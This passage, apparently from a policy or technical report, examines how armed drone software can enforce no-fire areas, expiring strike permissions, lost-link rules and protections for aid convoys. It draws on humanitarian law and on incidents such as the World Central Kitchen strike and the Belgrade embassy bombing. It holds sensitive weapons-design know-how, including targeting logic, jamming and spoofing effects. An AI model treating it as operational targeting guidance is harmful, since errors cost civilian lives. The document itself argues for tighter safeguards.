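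Because an order takes longer to prepare than to carry out, staff work on several at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) describes five in progress at once, at stages from planning to assessment. One division prepares future orders while another runs the current one and publishes changes to it, so a limit added to the current order can be missing from the next. Suppose the operations staff close a zone at 22:00 for two days. If nobody copies the closure into the next day's airspace control order, which is already in production, the drone will drop the zone when it changes orders. The ground station should compare the two orders before the changeover and prompt a person to review every restriction missing from the new one.

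Attacks do not have to wait for the cycle. The U.S. Air Force's 2016 doctrine rejects the belief that requests must arrive 72 to 96 hours in advance, because aircraft can strike within minutes of receiving new information. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Major General Thomas Deale, at a 2016 conference, called the 72-hour schedule "archaic" and compared it to broadcast television in an age of on-demand viewing. He expected strike aircraft to take off with only a general idea of where to go and to receive their targets late in the mission. A drone used this way would need data on protected sites across a much larger area, because nobody would know at take-off where it would attack.

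Airspace orders also change often, and according to Fillman and DeFore, past large-scale operations may have needed up to 12 updates a day in their opening phase. If these were evenly spaced, a convoy at 30 km/h could travel 60 km in the two hours between them, six times the length of the engagement area. A change at a random moment would wait an hour on average for the next update. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* allows changes at set intervals or whenever the operation needs them, and issuing them as needed shortens that wait.

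More updates also mean more chances to miss one. If each update has an independent 2% chance of failing to reach a given drone, a drone that is sent 12 updates a day will miss at least one on about 22% of days. In a group of ten drones, at least one will miss an update on about 91% of days.

When an operation is too urgent for any formal change, the U.S. Air Force expects controllers to keep aircraft and fires apart in real time. Fillman and DeFore mention that the kill box manual has options for targets that appear too suddenly for an update. A pilot can follow a spoken instruction, but a drone's software keeps applying the limits it has stored. The operator therefore needs a way to close an area on the drone immediately. Opening an area should still require the full procedure, because wrongly opening one usually does more harm than wrongly closing one.

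### Versions, times and acknowledgements

Each update needs a version number so that the drone can detect a missed one. A drone that holds version 7 and receives version 9 can request version 8. But if version 8 is the latest and never arrives, the drone can't tell from the updates it has received that it missed one. The ground station should therefore send a short signed message every minute or so with the time and the current version number. If that number is higher than its own, the drone requests the update. If no message arrives for several minutes, the drone treats its limits as unconfirmed. A version check before take-off can also expose missing data, such as the no-strike information that an American crew lacked when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

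The number should come with a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the full contents. Otherwise, two ground stations could hold different limits both numbered 8.

Start and end times let drones change their limits together without needing a message when the change takes effect. Suppose version 4 of corridor H7 moves the start of the evening helicopter traffic from 18:00 to 17:30. A drone that loads this version at 15:00 will stay out of the corridor from 17:30 even if its link has failed by then. This depends on an accurate clock, and many drones take the time from satellite signals, so a false signal could delay a restriction or prolong a permission. The monitor needs its own clock and should reject sudden jumps in the time it receives.

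A digital signature prevents an enemy from forging or altering an update, but not from recording a genuine one and sending it again later. If the drone accepted a repeated version 7 after loading version 8, it would lose the newer limits. It should therefore reject any version lower than the one it has loaded. A headquarters that wants to return to the limits in version 7 has to issue them as version 9.

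The U.S. Air Force asks its staff to obtain receipts for the tasking order only "as required/able". A receipt shows that a unit has the order, but not that a particular drone is enforcing it. The drone should acknowledge an update only after the new limits are in force, and include their version number and fingerprint. The 2024 manual also calls for backup ways of delivering orders when the usual network fails. A drone that receives an update by a backup route should check and acknowledge it in the same way.

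Acknowledgements can get lost too. If the battalion receives none, it cannot tell whether the drone missed the update or only the reply failed. Confirming the acknowledgement does not help, because that message can also fail. The battalion should assume the drone may hold either version.

### When a group holds two versions

Suppose six drones are working in the engagement area. Version 8 moves the battalion's 2 by 2 km no-fire area 2 km east because the patrols have moved there. Three drones have loaded version 8, and the other three still hold version 7.

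If a shared program assigns each target to any drone whose limits allow the shot, it will bypass the limits in both versions. For example, when version 8 blocks a shot at a target among the patrols, the program gives the target to a drone with version 7, and that drone fires.

Let F₇ and F₈ be the areas that versions 7 and 8 forbid. If any drone may fire where its own version permits, the group protects only F₇ ∩ F₈, the ground that both versions forbid. The two areas do not overlap, so neither is protected. Until every drone has confirmed version 8, the whole group should treat F₇ ∪ F₈ as forbidden. This closes 8 square kilometres, or 13% of the engagement area, instead of 4.

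Headquarters can do this by splitting the change into two updates. The first adds the eastern area, and the second removes the western area after all six drones have acknowledged the first. Drones can also pass signed updates to each other. If one drone still does not respond, the patrols should stay out of the new ground until that drone's permission to fire expires.

Changes to flying heights need a different solution, because a drone in flight always occupies some height. Suppose version 7 puts drone A at 500 to 600 m and drone B at 600 to 700 m, and version 8 swaps them. If only A receives the update, both drones will fly at 600 to 700 m. It is safer to move A to an empty height band first, then B into A's old band, and finally A into B's old band, with a confirmation after each step.

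A drone and its ground station can also hold different versions of the limits after control passes from one operator to another in flight. *JP 3-30* requires a clear transfer of authority for such a handover. If the new operator's ground station holds an older version than the drone, the drone should keep its own and report the difference.

### What expires and what stays

When a drone loses its link and nobody can renew its permissions to attack, those permissions should lapse, but its prohibitions should stay in force. Otherwise, it could keep attacking in a kill box that the division had closed, or lose the restriction that protects a clinic on the no-strike list.

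Software can treat a permission as a lease that expires unless it is renewed. Suppose the permission to attack in a kill box lasts 10 minutes and the ground station renews it every 2 minutes. The division wants to close the box at 14:00 so that its troops can enter, but jamming blocks the message. The ground station stops renewing the permission at 14:00, so it expires by 14:10. If the drone's clock may be wrong by 30 seconds, the troops can enter at 14:10:30 even though nobody has been able to contact the drone. The release check already compares the expiry time with the time of impact, so no weapon should still be falling. A shorter lease would let the troops enter sooner, but brief interruptions to the link would cause more attacks to fail.

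| Limit | Rule after the link fails |
|---|---|
| Kill box or free-fire area | The permission lapses when its lease ends |
| Approval for a single strike | Lapses at its expiry time |
| Engagement area | Permission inside lapses; the ban on force outside stays |
| No-fire area | Stays until a signed removal arrives |
| No-strike entry | Stays until a signed removal arrives |
| Corridor with published hours | Stays closed after its end time, except for an agreed route home |

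The engagement area permits force inside it and bans force outside it, so a program that deletes the whole record when the permission expires would also delete the ban.

The corridor's end time is unreliable because the drone may have missed an extension. Helicopter traffic in H7 is due to end at 19:30. If the drone loses contact at 19:00 and the controlling agency then extends the traffic to 20:00, the drone could follow the old time and fly into the helicopters' path.

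Renewing a permission should require more than a working radio link to the drone. The ground station may lose contact with the division but still reach the drone, and the station's computer could then keep renewing a permission that the division has withdrawn. The 10 minutes should therefore count from the division's last confirmation. The link to the drone may also work in only one direction, so that the drone receives renewals while its operator sees no video. To rule out renewals in that case, the drone can send a random number with its video and accept only renewals that contain that number.

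These rules still leave a serious gap, because a prohibition covers a fixed place and the people it is meant to protect can move. Suppose the drone loses its link at 08:50, and at 09:00 the clinic's staff take their patients to an empty warehouse 3 km away. The drone is still barred from striking the abandoned compound, but its data contain no prohibition on striking the warehouse.

When the lease ends, withdrawing all permission to fire is simpler than widening the margins with time, as the drone does when its position becomes uncertain. After t seconds, people who move at speed v may be v × t from where they were. A convoy at 30 km/h may be 5 km away after 10 minutes, and after 20 minutes it may have crossed the full length of the engagement area. Margins that grow at this rate would soon close the whole area.

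A perfect link would let the force pass on what it learns to its vehicles, but their limits could still be out of date because families who flee a village rarely tell the army their route.

### What the drone does after losing its link

*JP 3-30* requires lost-link profiles to be safe, follow the airspace control order and keep clear of other users. Planners also have to prepare for losing satellite navigation and for recovering a possibly armed drone at a diversion base that has a suitable landing crew. A profile that complied with the order at take-off can conflict with a later update, as with the closed return corridor. The ground station should check the stored profile after every change, while it can still send a new one.

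Returning to base is the most predictable response to a lost link, and controllers who know the route can keep it clear. But it lets an enemy end a mission by jamming the link, and a drone that always takes the same route home is easy to ambush.

Loitering gives the link time to recover, which works when a hill briefly blocks the signal. Within a jammer's range, loitering only drains the battery, so the drone should first fly back to where it last had contact. Planners have to reserve airspace for the loiter circle.

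If the drone has useful reconnaissance to do, it can continue with its weapons locked. It then poses less danger to people on the ground, but it may not receive a new helicopter route. Headquarters can reduce that risk if it knows the drone's planned path and the latest time it will leave the area.

The most controversial option is to let the drone complete an attack under a short-lived authority. The argument for it is that jamming should not protect a missile launcher that an operator has already identified and approved for attack. The argument against it is that nobody can call off the strike if people approach.

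One way to limit the authority is to have it expire before anyone could reach the danger area. Suppose the launcher stands in open country, 900 m from the nearest road, and the danger area extends 200 m around it, allowing for the weapon's footprint and errors in aim and target position. A vehicle leaving the road at 10 m/s would take 70 seconds to cover the 700 m to the edge of that area. The weapon should therefore hit within 70 seconds of the operator's last clear view. A drone 4 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, so it could not use this authority. The 70-second limit also assumes that the operator's last view showed everyone nearby, including people inside buildings and vehicles.

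The drone in the example should by default lock its weapons as soon as it loses the link, return to the last point of contact, wait there for a fixed time and then fly home. A force that wants the short-lived authority should grant it separately for each attack and never for a target near the clinic. When the link returns, the drone should confirm its version of the limits before anyone restores its permission to fire. Otherwise, an enemy who switches a jammer on and off could leave it able to fire under old limits.

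Jamming in Ukraine has pushed designers towards more onboard autonomy. On some attack drones, the operator selects a target and software then tracks it by camera during the final approach, when the radio link often fails. Other drones unwind a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable can still carry a new no-fire area or an order to stop, but camera tracking only helps the drone reach its target. As drones become able to attack from farther away without a link, more can change on the ground before impact, so short leases become more important.

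The U.S. Air Force also expects adversaries to disrupt its communications and wants its personnel to act on the commander's intent when they are cut off. A drone that loses its link instead needs a rule that someone approved before the flight.

### Below the coordinating altitude

*JP 3-30* usually leaves small drones, those of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), off the air tasking order unless their altitude could bring them into conflict with other aircraft. Their operators still have to follow the airspace control order where it applies. A small drone can therefore be subject to a corridor even though the helicopter crews using that corridor have no entry for the drone in their orders.

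The airspace control authority can delegate control of the air below the coordinating altitude to units that can manage it. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, an advisory whose references date it to August 2025 or later, notes that ground forces publish airspace procedures in their own operation orders. Anyone who loads limits onto a company's drone therefore has to collect them from those orders too.

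A small drone with a 25-minute battery that takes 5 minutes to replace can also complete four flights between updates two hours apart. A platoon can decide to fly a drone, launch it and land it before a higher headquarters has processed an airspace request.

MWCOE's *Controlling the Low Airspace*, from a NATO-linked centre for mountain warfare, describes the result in the airspace below about 300 m, where platoons and companies fly drones without a unified control structure, in the same valleys as helicopters and aircraft that support ground troops. Hills regularly block the line of sight, so links fail even without enemy jamming. The number of aircraft rises while each unit knows less about the others. This account comes from a workshop and contains no collision figures or trial results, but the mechanism is plausible.

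MWCOE considers central control of every drone unrealistic and unnecessary. It suggests that the controllers who already direct air attacks for ground troops could pass on what they know about drone activity, since even partial knowledge reduces the risk. It also recommends adapting simple measures from fire support, such as height bands, time windows and assigned areas.

These measures suit small drones because the drone's software can enforce them without a link. Corridor H7 begins 150 m above the ground, so the battalion could give company drones a standing ceiling of 100 m. It could also assign a valley to one platoon from 14:00 to 14:30. To follow both limits, a drone needs only its position, its height and a clock.

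A height band can still fail in the mountains if the drone measures height from its take-off point. If a platoon launches from a ridge 250 m above the valley floor, a drone limited to 100 m above take-off can fly 350 m above the valley, in the middle of the helicopter corridor. The software needs a terrain map, or the platoon has to set a lower ceiling for each launch site.

MWCOE argues that users must now coordinate while sharing the same space, because keeping them apart is no longer enough. The U.S. Air Force argues that existing doctrine is an adequate foundation and that the difficulty is managing so many drones. For onboard limits, fixed separation is the better starting point, because coordination requires messages that may not arrive. Where a valley is too narrow for separate bands, the units can take turns using it.

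The Air Force's advisory also leaves open who has authority to prevent friendly fire when crewed aircraft, drones, loitering munitions and artillery conflict, and whether a loitering munition counts as an aircraft or as fires. The munition's classification determines which measures apply. If programmers treat it only as an aircraft, its software may fail to enforce a no-fire area, and if they treat it only as fires, the software may fail to enforce a restricted operations zone. Until doctrine specifies the classification, the software should enforce both kinds of limit.

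## Protected people and objects that no boundary marks

A drone that stores every up-to-date limit still has no entry for an ambulance on its way to a clinic, because its map marks only fixed places. Aid convoys and families fleeing on foot also move, and a soldier who surrenders becomes protected wherever he is. Other protected places are fixed but never listed, such as an ordinary home or a cellar that neighbours turned into a shelter last night.

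Absence from a list or map is not evidence that something may be attacked. In the list check given earlier, "lists allow release" is true for every object, such as a bakery, that nobody has entered. A program that took this result as identifying a target would treat a whole unlisted town as one. When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is a civilian object. A force therefore needs a positive reason to attack.

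### Four legal duties

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers qualifies only during that use and may return to civilian work within an hour. Combatants who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness, are no longer lawful targets.

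*Verification* means doing everything feasible to check that a target is a military objective and has no special protection. *Proportionality* prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Indirect harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable. *Precaution* means taking other feasible steps to reduce harm, such as choosing a different weapon, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

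These duties depend on facts that sensors capture poorly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 reissued with a summary in March 2026, gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. To a sensor, he may look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A camera would record the same scene whether a civilian steals weapons from a base for personal gain or to help the enemy, but he keeps his protection in the first case and loses it in the second for as long as he takes part in hostilities.

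### What verification consists of

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four tasks. The table applies them to the drone in the example, whose operator approves each strike, and to the Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for radar signals by itself.

| Task | Question | Drone with an operator | Harpy |
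|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | What do sensors and reports show? | Camera, intelligence staff | Munition's receiver |
| Assessing reliability | How good and how recent is the information? | Operator and staff | Munition, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Legal characterisation | Does this count as a military objective? | Commander, with legal advice | People, before launch |
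| Individuation | Is this the actual object to be attacked? | Operator, just before release | Munition |

The Harpy's task is fairly simple because the hostile radar signal it detects is also what defines its targets. A weapon that recognises vehicles by camera has a harder task because it relies on learned features, such as shape, that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. A lorry carrying a long pipe may match the shape of a rocket launcher without having any military use.

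The duty to verify a target also continues until the attack. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian manuals under which staff must keep reassessing a target even after it is on an approved list. States differ on how certain an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. A match score of 0.51 might meet the Norwegian standard if it were a true probability, but it would hardly meet the French one. Sari rejects any fixed threshold because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause.

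### Can a commander decide in advance?

When a commander activates a weapon that will find its own targets, nobody yet knows which object it will attack. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete target verification at that point, because the law requires verifying the specific object and not just its category. Nor can the commander complete the proportionality assessment, since nobody can estimate the harm around a target whose location is unknown.

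The ICRC instead starts from the principle that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. If a weapon acts without human intervention after activation, humans must make that determination before activating it, for every strike that anyone or anything might trigger throughout the area and period in which it operates. This requires strict constraints, so the ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban the use of such weapons against people, limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, and restrict their use to situations without civilians.

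Sari objects that only two positions are consistent. One is that the law reserves every legal assessment for humans, which would make any weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The other is that a machine may perform some of the assessment, and the question is then how well it does so.

This objection has a good reply. Marco Sassòli, another international lawyer, accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and space if they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them. If the limits are so tight that only a rocket launcher can trigger a strike, the commander has arguably judged every object the weapon could attack. The dispute is about whether judging a sufficiently narrow description counts as judging the object itself.

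The engagement area shows how narrow the description has to be. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search all 60 square kilometres for rocket launchers for two hours. Thirty civilian lorries an hour use the roads, and the software mistakes 1% of them for launchers. The chance that it mistakes at least one of the 60 lorries is about 45%. Cutting the mission to ten minutes reduces the number of lorries to five and the chance to about 5%, which is still high for a weapon that nobody will stop.

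The commander could instead limit the munition's search to one square kilometre of open ground that no vehicle but a tracked launcher can reach. This excludes the lorries but not people on foot, who can walk 840 m in ten minutes. Because the munition's effects radius is 150 m, the commander needs to know that nobody is within 990 m of the square at activation, which means searching about 8 square kilometres. If that search is thorough, the advance judgement is credible, but it does little to protect the crew. They may climb out of a burning launcher with their hands up, and a munition that recognises only the launcher will not detect them.

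No one can honestly judge the whole engagement area in advance, with its clinic, ambulances and roads. The disagreement between Sari and the ICRC matters less while the datalink works, because the operator can examine each target. Under Sari's reading, all other things being equal, forces must involve people where this is feasible and people can verify targets with more confidence than the machine. If jamming cuts the link, Sari would allow full delegation to a sufficiently capable system when the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm, while the ICRC would allow only what a human has already assessed. Both positions are compatible with locking the weapons when the link is lost, the default proposed earlier for the drone.

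### Humanitarian notification

Aid organisations can tell armed forces where they work and how they plan to travel, a process called humanitarian notification or deconfliction. The information often passes through an intermediary, such as the United Nations' humanitarian office. In Gaza, organisations send it to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, whose liaison section passes details of approved movements to the military's Southern Command.

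The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024) describes how the charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) used this system. Its requests followed an agreed template and listed the task, the vehicles, the planned route and the people travelling, with photographs. Trips to or from the jetty where aid arrived by sea also needed approval in real time. Waiting for this approval could delay a delivery until after dark, when drone crews could no longer see the logos on the vehicles' roofs.

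Protection cannot depend on notification. A civilian ambulance has the same legal protection whether or not its driver has sent a form, and local volunteers may never have heard of the procedure. Others know about it but don't take part, because a list of clinics and routes would help anyone who wanted to attack them, and an organisation can't take back its coordinates once it has sent them. Software should therefore use a notification to add a block, and never treat the lack of a notification as suspicious.

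Coordination can also fail as the protected vehicle arrives. In January 2024, the Israeli military tried to arrange with the Red Crescent for an ambulance to reach two girls trapped in a car in Gaza. According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe* (2026), the military says a shell was fired towards the ambulance when it arrived, and its crew died. The military announced an investigation in August 2026.

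### The World Central Kitchen strike

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen as they drove away from a food delivery. The fullest public account is the Australian Government report by Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal. He had no power to compel evidence, but he interviewed Israeli officers and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

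WCK had arranged the delivery with the liaison section days ahead. The military issued an operations order for it but sent the detailed movement plan some hours later. According to the military's internal investigation, the mission details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. Eight lorries finished loading at the jetty at about 20:30, then waited for permission to leave.

As the convoy drove to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, a local guard on top of one lorry fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander saw this on the drone video and took it as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the aid. The liaison section tried to contact the convoy and eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States, which exchanged text messages with a worker in Gaza. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges appear to have continued after the strikes began.

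At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, including two to four men whom brigade officers classified as Hamas, moved around the escort vehicles. The officers asked to strike the vehicles. Higher command refused because the aid lorries were too close, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. Then a drone operator thought he saw a WCK driver put a gun into a vehicle.

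Three WCK vehicles left for the coast, while the local guards drove north in their own vehicle. Brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that the WCK vehicles had become lawful targets. Drones hit all three between 23:09 and 23:13. Survivors of the first strike ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second strike ran to the third. Binskin estimates that the strikes killed one, two and four people respectively. The attack cell did not re-identify its target before the second and third strikes, which violated the military's rules.

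The vehicles were in a "humanitarian fire control zone", where any strike needed the division commander's approval, but brigade staff reasoned that they could strike without it. Software that required the commander's signed approval would have blocked the first strike until he gave it. He might have approved the strike based on the same mistaken report, though he had just told his staff not to strike near convoys.

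### Where the accounts differ

WCK called the strikes a direct attack, and its founder, José Andrés, said the military had hit the convoy "systematically, car by car". The military called them a grave mistake, and Binskin also concluded that it had not knowingly attacked WCK. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. In August 2026 it decided against a criminal investigation, which Britain, Canada and Australia called "shameful".

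The route is also in dispute. WCK said in 2024 that everybody in the Israeli military knew its movements. In its August decision, the military maintained that the convoy had left the coordinated route (The Irish Times, *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision*, 2026). Binskin agrees that the convoy took a different route, but Israeli investigators told him they discovered this only later. The WCK vehicles' final turn south towards Rafah came after the decision to strike. Neither deviation can therefore explain the attack.

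WCK and its security contractor had a policy that nobody should be armed. Binskin could not establish how armed men came to guard the delivery, or rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired people with links to Hamas. WCK rejects allegations of such links as "false and outrageous". *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes* (Abushamala, 2026) reports that the brigade's dismissed chief of staff still defends the decision. When an interviewer asked whether the strikes had killed any armed Palestinians, he answered: "Maybe one, or maybe none." The military has said that the supposed gun was a bag.

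WCK wants an independent investigation. The family of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian who died, has criticised the military for withholding recordings of what drone operators and commanders said to each other. Those recordings could help settle some of these points.

### Exclusion zones that move

Binskin recommended that aid organisations share their vehicles' satellite-tracked positions with the military. A drone could use these to keep a no-strike zone around each vehicle, but the zone has to be large because the vehicle may move between reporting its position and a weapon landing.

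Suppose a convoy drives at 15 m/s and reports its position every 30 seconds, and each report takes 10 seconds to reach the drone. The convoy may be 600 m from its last known position, and it can travel another 375 m during a weapon's 25-second fall. Adding the 210 m used for the clinic gives a radius of 1,185 m, or an area of about 4.4 square kilometres. Reporting every 5 seconds with a 2-second delay reduces the radius to 690 m and the area to 1.5 square kilometres.

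If the tracker's signal is lost, the zone has to grow by 900 m a minute, and the software should suspend attacks wherever the convoy could be until someone locates it by other means. The software must not delete the zone, because jamming, a flat battery and a direct hit all cause the same loss of signal.

Each vehicle also needs its own tracker. At the warehouse in Gaza, the parked aid lorries gave the WCK vehicles some protection because higher command would not approve a strike so close to the lorries. A zone attached only to the lorries would not have covered the WCK vehicles after they drove off.

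A tracker shows where a device is, but not who is in the vehicle. Fighters could steal an aid lorry, or move its tracker to a rocket launcher, and the zone would protect them. A commander who suspects this should be able to lift the zone, but only after contacting the organisation or confirming the theft from another source. The delay would sometimes let a launcher escape, but it is worth accepting because a suspected hijacking led officers to attack the WCK vehicles.

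Live positions also increase the fear of misuse, because they reveal where aid workers are now. A neutral office could hold the positions and tell the force only whether a proposed strike is too close to one, though a drone without a communications link could not use this check. An attacker could still find a convoy by asking about many places in turn, so the office would have to limit and record the questions.

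### Emblems that sensors can read

A visible emblem needs no prior list, so it is useful for a new field hospital or an unregistered ambulance. It fails when the sensor cannot detect it. The drone operators could not see the roof logos on the WCK vehicles at night, and Binskin recommended markers that work by day and by night. Heat-reflecting panels or infrared lights could do this for cameras that detect the right wavelength. A detector would also have to be trained to recognise the marking, and one trained only on the red cross, red crescent and red crystal would have missed WCK's logo even in daylight.

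Repeated images of a vehicle improve the chance of detecting its emblem less than they seem to, because darkness or mud that hides the emblem in one image usually hides it in the others. If a detector finds an emblem in 30% of images taken at night, ten independent images would give it a 97% chance of finding the emblem at least once, but the real chance may be little better than 30%. Tests therefore have to count vehicles rather than images, and report results for night, smoke and dirt separately.

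A digital emblem uses data instead of paint to mark something as protected. The ICRC has worked on one for the computer systems of medical services and aid organisations, so that an attacker's software can recognise them as protected. An ambulance could broadcast a similar signed message by radio, with the time and its position included so that nobody could reuse a recording elsewhere. Someone who stole the transmitter could still send validly signed messages, and an enemy could listen for the broadcasts to find ambulances. Medical crews should therefore decide for themselves whether to transmit.

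Using a protective emblem such as the red cross to shelter fighters is unlawful, and each abuse makes soldiers less willing to trust the emblem. Software should still treat anything that displays it as protected until a person has reviewed the case.

### Recognising people and vehicles

Software can also look for protected people and objects directly, such as ambulances, children or a person with raised hands. Sari describes a related option, a weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Such a weapon would not have to assess proportionality, which he considers beyond current AI. He warns that this restriction severely limits the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to people.

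The drone can use such a detector as an extra block, just as it adds an unlisted clinic. A false alarm then prevents an attack, and enemies will exploit that by raising their hands or driving ambulances. A missed detection leaves the other checks in place, but operators may come to treat the lack of a detection as clearance to attack. If the detector recognises 95% of ambulances, it misses one in 20, and those are likely to be the muddy, damaged or improvised ones that an operator would also find hard to recognise. The screen should therefore show only positive detections and never a message such as "no protected objects".

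### A person's check before force

A human check can use information that no sensor has, such as a telephone call from an aid worker. Such a check can still fail, as it did in the WCK strike, where people made every decision. They watched the same video with the same belief about Hamas, and Binskin thinks confirmation bias probably made the mistake worse.

As with a commander's override, the person who approves a strike therefore needs to consult a separate source, such as the liaison office or the approved movement plan. Software can require a record of that consultation and reject any made before the target last moved. It can also limit each approval to one object, so that permission to strike the first vehicle expires with that strike. In Gaza, the strikes were about two minutes apart. Requiring a new identification before each one would have given the officers two chances to ask why people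 were running from one marked car to the next. Six of the seven deaths may have come after the first of those chances.

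## Incidents with outdated, missing or misread boundaries

The officers behind the World Central Kitchen strike had a zone on their map and an approval rule for it, but found reasons to disregard both. In six other attacks between 1994 and 2026, the boundary, list or clearance was out of date, missing from the cockpit or misunderstood. People planned and approved all six attacks, and crews flew five of them, so any lesson for uncrewed vehicles is an inference.

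The test for each case is whether software would have stopped the attack by strictly enforcing the data the force held at the time. The answer often depends on where the data was, because a headquarters may hold a list that the aircraft lacks. The test somewhat overstates how useful software would have been, because it relies on hindsight about which entry mattered. A designer has to protect thousands of entries without knowing which one will matter.

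### Northern Iraq, 1994: two sets of instructions

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were flying inside the no-fly zone the fighters were patrolling. The Air Force released its accident board's findings that July.

The measure that failed was a transponder code, the number an aircraft sends back when queried by radar. The coalition had set one code for aircraft inside the zone and another for aircraft outside it. The Army crews kept the outside code after they entered because they were working from different instructions and nobody had told them to change it. When the lead fighter queried the helicopters, it did not receive the expected code. A second, encrypted system also failed to give a steady friendly reply.

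The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them because the rules called for fighters to search the zone by radar before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters, however, routinely went in earlier. Controllers on an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters as friendly for part of the flight but did not warn the fighters. The fighter pilots then flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

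Software on the fighters would have compared the helicopters' reply with the code in the fighters' order and correctly reported a mismatch. A good rule would not treat a mismatch as proof that an aircraft is hostile, but the pilots thought they had seen that proof themselves. A block on firing at anything the AWACS had labelled friendly might have worked, but only if the label was still there when the fighters closed in.

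The easier remedy is to compare the two units' orders before takeoff. The fingerprint described earlier works for this only if the units compare their fingerprints with each other, because each unit's copy could be complete and correctly signed but still differ from the other's.

### Belgrade, 1999: an embassy at its old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had proposed the intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee in July. The Chinese government did not accept that the bombing had been a mistake.

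According to Tenet, the officer who located the target had the right street address but no coordinates. He worked out a position from the house numbers on parallel streets, a method that assumes the numbers run evenly along both. The position he got was that of the embassy, roughly 300 m from the agency.

The next safeguard was a check against databases of places to avoid. The embassy had moved to a new part of the city in 1996, but the databases still gave its former address, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. An intelligence officer who doubted the target raised his concern before the strike but could not stop it.

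A hard limit would not have prevented this strike. The software would have protected an address that the diplomats had left three years earlier and allowed the strike on the building where they worked. Wider margins wouldn't have helped either, because the old address was in a different part of the city. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, as an uncrewed vehicle would have done.

If the database had contained the new embassy's outline, a no-strike block would have stopped the attack even though the target's coordinates were wrong. This is the main argument for checking protected sites separately from targets, because a mistaken strike like the one in Belgrade then requires errors in both the target's coordinates and the protected-site data.

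### Tarnak Farm, 2002: a range the pilots did not know about

In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot dropped a laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers who were training at night at Tarnak Farm, a live-fire range near Kandahar, Afghanistan. The bomb killed four and wounded eight. A Canadian board of inquiry and an American-led coalition board investigated.

The ground force knew about the exercise, but nobody had told the two F-16 pilots. They saw the flashes of the soldiers' weapons and thought someone was shooting at their aircraft. One asked for permission to fire his cannon, and the controllers told him to hold fire. He then announced that he was acting in self-defence and released the bomb. The coalition board mainly blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline, and also criticised their unit's leadership.

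A no-fire area around the range would have blocked the bomb's release, but the aircraft had never received one. A check for a controller's approval would also have stopped the release, because the controllers had refused permission, and such a check needs no map of the range.

The self-defence claim complicates the answer, because if a crew could lift the block by declaring an emergency, the software would have allowed them to drop this bomb. The rule suggested earlier for the battalion's no-fire area would have kept the block in place, since only the commander of troops under attack could invoke self-defence, and nobody on the ground at Tarnak Farm was asking for help.

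### Nasiriyah, 2003: Marines ahead of the supposed front

On 23 March 2003, American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines north of a canal at Nasiriyah in southern Iraq. Eighteen Marines died in the fighting there that day. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, released its investigation a year later. The investigators attributed eight deaths to enemy fire but could not establish whether the enemy or the A-10s caused the other ten.

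An air controller with a different company had cleared the attack. He believed his own unit was in the lead and everyone north of the canal was an enemy, but another company had already passed through the town and crossed the canal. The boundary was his belief about where the friendly troops ended, and no commander had drawn it on a map or issued it as an order.

The A-10 pilots had a clearance from a qualified controller, so software that only checked for one would have allowed the attack. The investigators found that the controller had used a form of clearance that needed his battalion commander's approval, which he had not obtained. Software that required this approval would have blocked the attack until someone at battalion level had considered the request. That person might not have known about the company across the canal, since the battalion was having trouble with its radios.

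The most direct protection would have been a no-fire zone around each vehicle's reported position. The zone would have had to grow whenever the reports stopped, as with the aid convoys discussed earlier. At Nasiriyah, that might have blocked air attacks on much of the town while Marines there were asking for help.

### Kunduz, 2015: a list that never reached the aircraft

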